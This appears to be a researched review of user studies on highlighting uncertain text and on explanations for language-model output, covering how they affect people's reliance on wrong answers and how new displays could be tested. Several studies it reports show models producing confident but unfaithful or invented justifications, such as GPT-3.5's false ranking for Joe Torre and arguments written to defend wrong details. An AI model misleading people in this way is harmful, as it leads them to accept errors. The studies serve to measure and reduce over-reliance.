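Token probability can be useful if the display applies it only to details that matter. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 120 people used a search tool to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. The tool, which ran on GPT-3, colored only the measurements. It showed those with a probability of 50% or less in red, and in one version it showed the rest in green.

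The researchers supplied the model with correct measurements for the first two comparisons. For the third, they withheld the correct measurements from the first search, so the model often gave a wrong figure to which it assigned a low probability. In that comparison, 26% of people chose the right vehicle without colors, 58% with red and green, and 53% with red alone. On the two easier comparisons, accuracy was high and similar in all groups, so the colors didn't noticeably make people reject correct answers.

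The improvement came mostly from further searches. Among people who began by asking the tool for the full comparison, only 2 of 19 in the plain-text group made a meaningful follow-up search, whether the answer was right or wrong. In the groups with colors, 5 of 24 did so on the second comparison and 15 of 31 on the third, where the answers were less reliable.

The setup favored the highlights because the researchers had arranged for errors to come with low probabilities, and a second search gave the model the correct measurements. The experiment is good evidence that people will act on an accurate warning when checking is easy, but much weaker evidence that token probability would identify wrong figures in ordinary use.

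*The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* tested highlights based on comparing an answer with its source. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional companies with the help of a model's answer and source documents they could open with a click. GPT-5 decided which sentences to flag as faulty and classified 96.5% of all sentences correctly. That accuracy is unusually high, probably partly because the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose and GPT-5 had also generated the texts.

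People answered 78% of the quiz questions correctly without highlights and 84% with highlights in one color. With separate colors for contradictions and unsupported claims, they answered 88% correctly. The benefit of the second color could be due to chance, and people took about 11% longer with it.

The researchers then reversed the detector's labels on half of a further 20 answers. People scored 79% on the answers with reversed labels and 90% on the others. The 79% is about what people had scored without highlights, which suggests that unreliable highlights can cancel the benefit. This comparison is rough, because the questions were different from the earlier ones and everyone did them last.

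### Highlights that make wrong answers convincing

Some highlights mark what an answer takes from its source rather than what might be wrong. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a model repeats the question with its key facts marked, then writes out its reasoning and marks where it uses those facts. Matching colors let the reader trace each fact back to the question.

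The method made several models somewhat more accurate, but the researchers also wanted to know whether the colored highlights helped readers. They showed 63 students answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and gave them up to two minutes to judge each one. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same kinds of answers without them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
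|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |

People worked about 25% faster with highlights, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. That increase is probably not due to chance. They also judged right answers better with highlights, but their results varied so much that this improvement could easily be due to chance.

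Suppose a question is about a clinic with three wards of 40 beds each, and the model answers that 3 × 40 = 110. The display correctly highlights "3" and "40" because both come from the question. The "110" is wrong, but the matching colors can make the whole calculation look carefully checked.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so the highlights could still help on balance. By their figures, people make more correct decisions with highlights if more than about 75% of the answers are right. When 90% are right, highlights raise the share of correct decisions from 78% to 82%. Out of 1,000 answers, people would accept about 51 more right ones, but also 17 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the highlights do more harm than good.

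### Why the results disagree

The experiments tested very different things under the name of highlighting:

| Experiment | What a highlight signals | How well it picks out errors | How people could check | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | An improbable word | Not measured | Their own reasoning | More resistance to wrong law-test advice |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | An improbable word | Not measured | Links and web search | More agreement, right or wrong |
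| Vasconcelos and colleagues, token probability | An improbable token | Poorly | Running the code | No clear benefit |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, predicted edits | A token that others had changed | Very well | Running the code | Less code to write, possibly faster work |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | An improbable measurement | Well, by design | Another search | Twice as many correct choices when the model erred |
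| *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* | A sentence the source contradicts or doesn't back | Very well | The source documents | More correct quiz answers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A fact taken from the question | Not its purpose | The question itself | More wrong answers accepted |

The effect of a highlight seems to depend mostly on what it signals. Coloring every improbable word leads people to check harmless choices of wording. Coloring only measurements removes most of that problem, because two different volumes for the same cargo can't both be right. Highlights on facts from the question correctly show where those facts came from, but a reader can take them to mean that the answer is right.

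People also need a way to check what an accurate warning marks as doubtful. In the SUV experiment, they could search again to replace a doubtful measurement. With the law-test questions, they could only reread an argument that had already persuaded many of them. A red word there could make them doubt the advice, but they couldn't tell from it whether the advice was wrong. That would explain why people rejected more wrong advice and perhaps more right advice too.

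Being able to check the output isn't enough when the highlights are poor. Programmers could run their code with either kind of highlight, but only the edit-based ones helped. Even accurate highlights didn't help in Do and Geyer's experiment with biographies, where participants could consult Wikipedia. Participants may not have consulted it enough, or may have lost track of which details were wrong by the time they judged a statement.

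The experiments also differ in who took part, what they had to do and which model they used, so the pattern is only a plausible explanation. None varied both the accuracy of the highlights and people's ability to check while keeping everything else the same.

### Errors outside the highlights

When highlights catch most errors, the unmarked text is more reliable, so it's reasonable for people to check it less. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, the detector highlights about 5 of 30 details and misses an average of 0.6 of the three errors, so 2.4% of the unmarked details are wrong, compared with 10% of all the details.

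A reader who checks only the highlighted details will find at most 2.4 of the three errors on average, while one who checks all 30 details and spots 95% of the errors will find 2.85. The highlights save a great deal of time, but a careful reader who relies on them will miss more errors than before. They help a hurried reader who would otherwise have found only one error.

Several of the programmers whom Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed took unmarked code to be correct. One said they would assume the model "thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" passed all the tests but left the code unable to handle a special case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights missed the special case, compared with two of the eleven without highlights. Those three finished in 6.8 minutes on average, and the two without highlights in 7.5. The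 numbers are far too small to show that highlights caused neglect, but this is the kind of error to watch for. Highlights could not mark it because the problem was a missing step.

Programmers apparently edited unmarked code as much as they would have without highlights, although another of the paper's results looks like stronger evidence of neglect. Programmers with edit-based highlights left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged, while those without highlights left 79% of all tokens unchanged. But the 79% includes the tokens most in need of editing. If those tokens make up about the same share of the code in both conditions, programmers without highlights also left about 87% of the remaining tokens unchanged.

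How often users meet an unmarked error depends on the detector and on what counts as finding an error. Huang and Lane analyzed a prompted language model as a detector and found that its highlights covered at least part of 74.9% of the faulty spans that people had annotated. Another model classified 64% of the misses as labeling mistakes by the annotators. Excluding those, the detector missed about one faulty span in ten. But a highlight may cover only a small part of a span, so a reader could correct the highlighted phrase and leave the rest of the false claim in place. When the detector marked too little, its highlights were on average 31 words shorter than the annotated spans.

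Designers can at least avoid suggesting that unmarked text is safe. They might add a note to the clinic summary such as "Two details need checking; the search did not cover the rest", if that is true.

### Testing a new design

Highlights that help programmers may do nothing for someone editing medical summaries, so developers need to test their own display with their own users. A useful experiment would compare at least these versions, shown here with the clinic sentence:

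| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The clinic opened in 2012 with 40 beds and is the largest in the county. |
| Label alone | Low trust. The clinic opened in 2012 with 40 beds and is the largest in the county. |
| Label and accurate highlights | Low trust. The clinic opened in **2012** with 40 beds and **is the largest in the county**. |
| Label and random highlights | Low trust. The **clinic** opened in 2012 **with 40 beds and is the** largest in the county. |
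| Label and the detector's highlights | Low trust. The clinic opened in 2012 **with 40 beds and is the largest in the county**. |

Comparing perfect highlights with the label alone shows how much people could gain from knowing where the faults are. If perfect highlights don't help, a better detector won't either, and the developer should work on giving people an easier way to check. Testing the detector's own highlights shows how much of that gain remains despite its mistakes.

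A test of a detector's highlights needs to include random highlights for comparison, because any red mark may make people slow down or distrust the output. The random highlights should cover about as much text as the detector's. If people judge the output equally well with both, the location of the detector's highlights isn't helping them.

The experiment needs both correct and incorrect outputs, and some of the correct ones need false highlights. Otherwise participants can learn that any highlight means the output is wrong and reject it without reading. Asking them to correct the error, as well as accept or reject the output, shows whether they understood what was wrong. Some incorrect outputs should also contain an error outside the highlights. The developer can then measure neglect by comparing how often people catch that error when the highlights are elsewhere and when there are no highlights.

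Each output should appear in every display, but each participant should see it only once. Otherwise, one display could look better because its outputs were unusually easy. Participants should have the same sources and about as much time as in their normal work, and the developer should record whether they open the sources.

The two-stage design suits tasks in which people would form their own answer anyway. But Bo and colleagues note that answering first makes people think harder, which may reduce over-reliance even without highlights. An editor who receives a finished summary has no earlier answer of their own, so a more realistic test would show the output immediately and measure how often people accept correct summaries and reject incorrect ones.

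An experiment with realistic error rates needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong outputs that people resist, a developer needs about 385 judgments of wrong outputs for each display. If each participant sees 20 outputs and half are wrong, that takes about 39 people per display. If only 10% are wrong, it takes about 193 per display, or nearly 1,000 people for all five displays. The true numbers are somewhat higher because one person's judgments tend to be alike.

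Making half the outputs wrong and adjusting the results afterward, as in the calculations above, is a reasonable way to compare early designs, but it assumes that people behave the same no matter how often the model is wrong. Participants who keep finding errors will probably become more suspicious than ordinary users, who may see dozens of sound summaries before a bad one. The final design therefore needs a test at the error rate users will face, preferably over several sessions, so that people have time to learn how far they can trust the highlights.

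## What stated reasons do to people's judgment

Text that accompanies a model's output can argue that the output is right or give a reason to doubt it. For the clinic summary, the two might look like this:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Argument for the output | "The clinic opened in 2012, when the county was expanding its health services." |
| Reason to doubt it | "The source gives 2011." |

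Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, so they produce arguments for the output by default. The reason stated beside a "low trust" label is instead a reason to doubt the output. Researchers use the word "explanation" for both, but most of their experiments have tested only arguments for the output.

### Arguments for the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers had a paragraph of explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

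| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the model's mistakes sound plausible.

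By these figures, people make the most correct decisions with sources alone if fewer than about 57% of the model's answers are right. Above that, they do better with sources and an explanation, although they also accept more of the wrong answers.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

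Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance, and in only three questions, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

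### Explanations that people could not check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines how explanations affect people's judgment of an answer when they have no other way to judge it. In the study, 125 high school graduates each judged an AI's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different text with the answers. One group saw the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working toward an answer.

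| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that this group couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet they also write that reasoning traces and arguments for the answer significantly increased false trust.

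The clearest pattern is that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more right answers. The results for wrong answers are much less certain, because the paper reports no significance tests for them and each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

The participants' ratings were also poor evidence of whether an explanation was faithful. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so it had no access to how R1 reached its answers. Yet in 83% of cases participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning trace.

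Palod and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024). When people saw one response at a time, they rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. When they ranked several responses side by side, they trusted the ones with unfaithful explanations less. A user normally sees only one reason beside a trust label, with nothing to compare it with. Developers therefore can't count on users to notice unfaithful reasons, and have to test the detector itself.

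### Arguments on both sides

A one-sided argument can be less persuasive when the opposing argument appears beside it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims. Half the claims were true, and all were written to be hard to judge. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

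| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim. Showing them arguments on both sides instead raised their accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims GPT-3.5 got right. At these rates, showing both sides leads to more correct decisions overall only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of these claims, and current models would probably be wrong on fewer. People who read both sides were also no more accurate than people who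 read the passages.

Arguments for and against a claim can both sound convincing because a language model may invent evidence for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time in wins. GPT-3.5 repeated this ranking when arguing for the claim but correctly placed him fifth when arguing against it. Without the passages, readers had no good way to choose between the two arguments.

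In other cases, GPT-3.5 failed to produce an argument for the wrong side and gave the same answer twice. Participants cited this clue in 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgments. A stronger model might produce convincing arguments for either side, which would remove the clue.

The system writes an argument against every answer, so it gives readers a reason to doubt even the correct ones. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI solved a calculus problem correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any in the solution. Such an argument would fit almost any calculation, so it doesn't help the reader judge this one.

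### Full text, passages or an explanation

When a source is available, a system can show it instead of describing it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options with 162 people. Each person judged 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the detail's wording, and a third saw only a language model's explanation.

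| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Details accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the extracting AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. Let a be the share of right details that people accepted and c the share of wrong details that they caught. If exactly 30% of the details were wrong, the figures for the explanation group give:

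0.7a + 0.3c = 0.808

0.7a + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.865

Solving these gives c = 0.405, so people with explanations caught about 40% of the wrong details. The same calculation gives 74% for people with the full article and 81% for people with the passages. Irons and colleagues also directly compared the groups on wrong details, and the explanation group did significantly worse.

People with passages more often rejected details that were right. They accepted about 84% of them, compared with 91% for people with the article and 98% for people with explanations. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a detail, and participants may have rejected what they couldn't confirm. The gaps in acceptance were much larger for lists and summaries than for single facts such as a location.

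The instructions to participants probably made the explanations more persuasive. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each detail and explain why it thought the detail was correct or not. In fact, they had asked that AI to justify every detail, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained what was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. So participants often read an argument for the output while believing it was an independent check.

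A detector that gives reasons for its "high trust" labels could have the same effect. If it fails to catch the wrong year in the clinic summary and adds "The opening date and the number of beds match the source", the editor has even less reason to check.

### How far these results apply to reasons for doubt

These experiments suggest that a convincing explanation moves people toward its conclusion whether or not that conclusion is right. Reasons for doubt probably have the same effect, so they would make people reject more output, including some that is correct. This prediction fits Si and colleagues' finding that people were less accurate with two-sided arguments when GPT-3.5 was right.

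The effect could be much larger or smaller with a detector, though. A chatbot explains nearly every answer, and most of its answers are right, while a detector gives reasons only for text that it flags, and many of its flags are false. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, 53% of the highlights, and so of the stated reasons, would cast doubt on correct details.

A mistaken reason for doubt is also less harmful than a mistaken reason for trust, if people check it. An editor who believes a bad argument for "2012" leaves the error in the summary. If the summary correctly gives 2011 and the stated reason for doubt is "The source gives 2014", an editor who opens the source will see that the clinic expanded in 2014 and lose only a minute. But if the editor trusts the reason without looking, they will replace the correct year with a wrong one.

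### U-Lens

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reasons for doubt. The system it describes highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, as well as doubtful relations between two statements. A panel beside the text lists the highlights in order of priority. When the user selects one, a card explains what may be wrong and why it is worth checking, and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source, asking the model to clarify or discarding the statement.

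The priority of a word, sentence or passage is the estimated probability that it is unsupported, which a classifier computes from signals recorded while the model generated the text. These signals can indicate uncertainty, but they can't show, for example, that the model confused two cities. A suspicion as specific as that is therefore more a guess about what may have gone wrong than a faithful explanation of the priority.

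Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, each worked on two answers written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw only a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence, based on the same classifier. For each answer, they had to choose five statements to check, decide whether each was correct, and write a note for a teammate who would use the text.

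| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on sound text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments of checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences were significant except the one in correct judgments, which is the closest to a measure of appropriate reliance.

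That comparison is hard to interpret because people checked different statements with each display. With U-Lens, about 97% of the checked statements contained errors, so calling them all wrong would have scored about 97%. Participants scored 72.5%, so they evidently didn't just reject what the system marked as suspect, and 14 of them said they decided based on the evidence they found. Some of their mistakes may have happened when they found no clear evidence either way.

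The experiment also provides almost no evidence about false alarms. With U-Lens, participants together used only about two checks on sound text, far too few to show whether a convincing card makes people reject correct statements. A detector with more false alarms would be a harder test.

The effect of the reasons alone is unknown because U-Lens also had finer highlights, a ranking and suggested actions, which the sentence labels lacked. In interviews, 16 of the 18 participants said they used the ranking, scores and highlights to decide where to look first. These features probably account for much of the drop in wasted checks.

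The cards may have helped more once people had chosen what to check. Seventeen participants said the cards helped them identify what was in question, and ten said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. The average time from choosing an action to recording a decision fell from 211 to 159 seconds. But highlighting a few words instead of a whole sentence might have saved the same time without a card. People took the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, so the suggestions were not decisive.

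Eight participants found the cards too long or repetitive. One said that the system's reason for considering the text problematic mattered most, and that the rest could be shorter.

Six participants were concerned that following the system's suggestions broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Another said they would never check an error in a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked. Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people missed in unmarked text, so it's unclear how much this harmed the finished text.

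### Do reasons help by making checks cheaper?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it lowers that effort.

Suppose the clinic editor thinks there is a 30% chance that the year is wrong, and that an uncaught mistake would take 10 minutes to fix later. A check is worth up to three minutes of the editor's time. If finding the year in a long source takes five minutes, the editor will skip the check. With the reason "The source gives 2011 on page 3", the check takes 20 seconds, so it is worth doing. With a vague reason such as "The summary may contain inaccuracies", the search still takes five minutes.

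*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out, for example, a highlighted path lets a person confirm it quickly. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction usually doesn't let people check whether the prediction is correct.

Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In the five tasks where explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score gave the same benefit without an explanation. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a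 matter of judgment.

They also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions, although developers still need it to find a detector's faults.

Several of the experiments fit the idea that passages and explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. The passages that Irons and colleagues supplied cut the time per correct judgment by 28%, and people caught at least as many errors as with the full article. Self-contradictory explanations fit too, because a reader can spot the contradiction without an outside source. When people in Si's experiment overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

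Other results are harder to reconcile with it. Kim's participants could open a source with one click, but 189 of the 308 never did. When the model was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful people opened sources.

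Kim's participants may well have had little to gain from checking, since the researchers paid them the same amount whatever they answered. Their failure to check could therefore still fit the account that people check only when the benefit is worth the effort. But a small benefit could explain almost any failure to check, so a proper test of the account would have to vary both the effort of checking and the reward for being right.

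A more serious difficulty is that a wrong explanation may mislead people even when they have the evidence in front of them and take the time to read it. Si's participants spent 2.7 minutes on each claim when they had both passages and an explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes when they had only passages, so they apparently did read the evidence. Yet when the explanation was wrong, people who had both judged only 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance.

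An explanation can also make it easier to decide without checking. In Irons's experiment, the group that saw explanations was the fastest but missed the most errors. If the experiment had measured only time, explanations would have looked like the best form of help.

If reasons help people by making a label easier to check, a display should quote the evidence in the reason where it can. For "2012", it could quote the source sentence "The clinic opened in 2011 with 40 beds", and the editor could compare the two at a glance. The source has no such sentence for "is the largest in the county", so a reason may help much less with unsupported additions than with contradictions.

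A direct test would give everyone the same highlights and change only the text beside them:

| Text beside the highlight on "2012" | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | How much the highlight does by itself |
| "The year looks wrong." | Whether a bare assertion is enough |
| "The source gives 2011." | Whether naming the right value helps |
| "The source reads: 'The clinic opened in 2011 with 40 beds.'" | Whether showing the evidence helps further |

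If reasons help mainly by making the text easier to check, the quotation should help people most, and the bare assertion should help little more than the highlight alone. If reasons mainly persuade, the bare assertion may lead people to reject nearly as much text as the quotation does. The test also needs false highlights, with reasons stated just as confidently, to measure how often people change something that was right.
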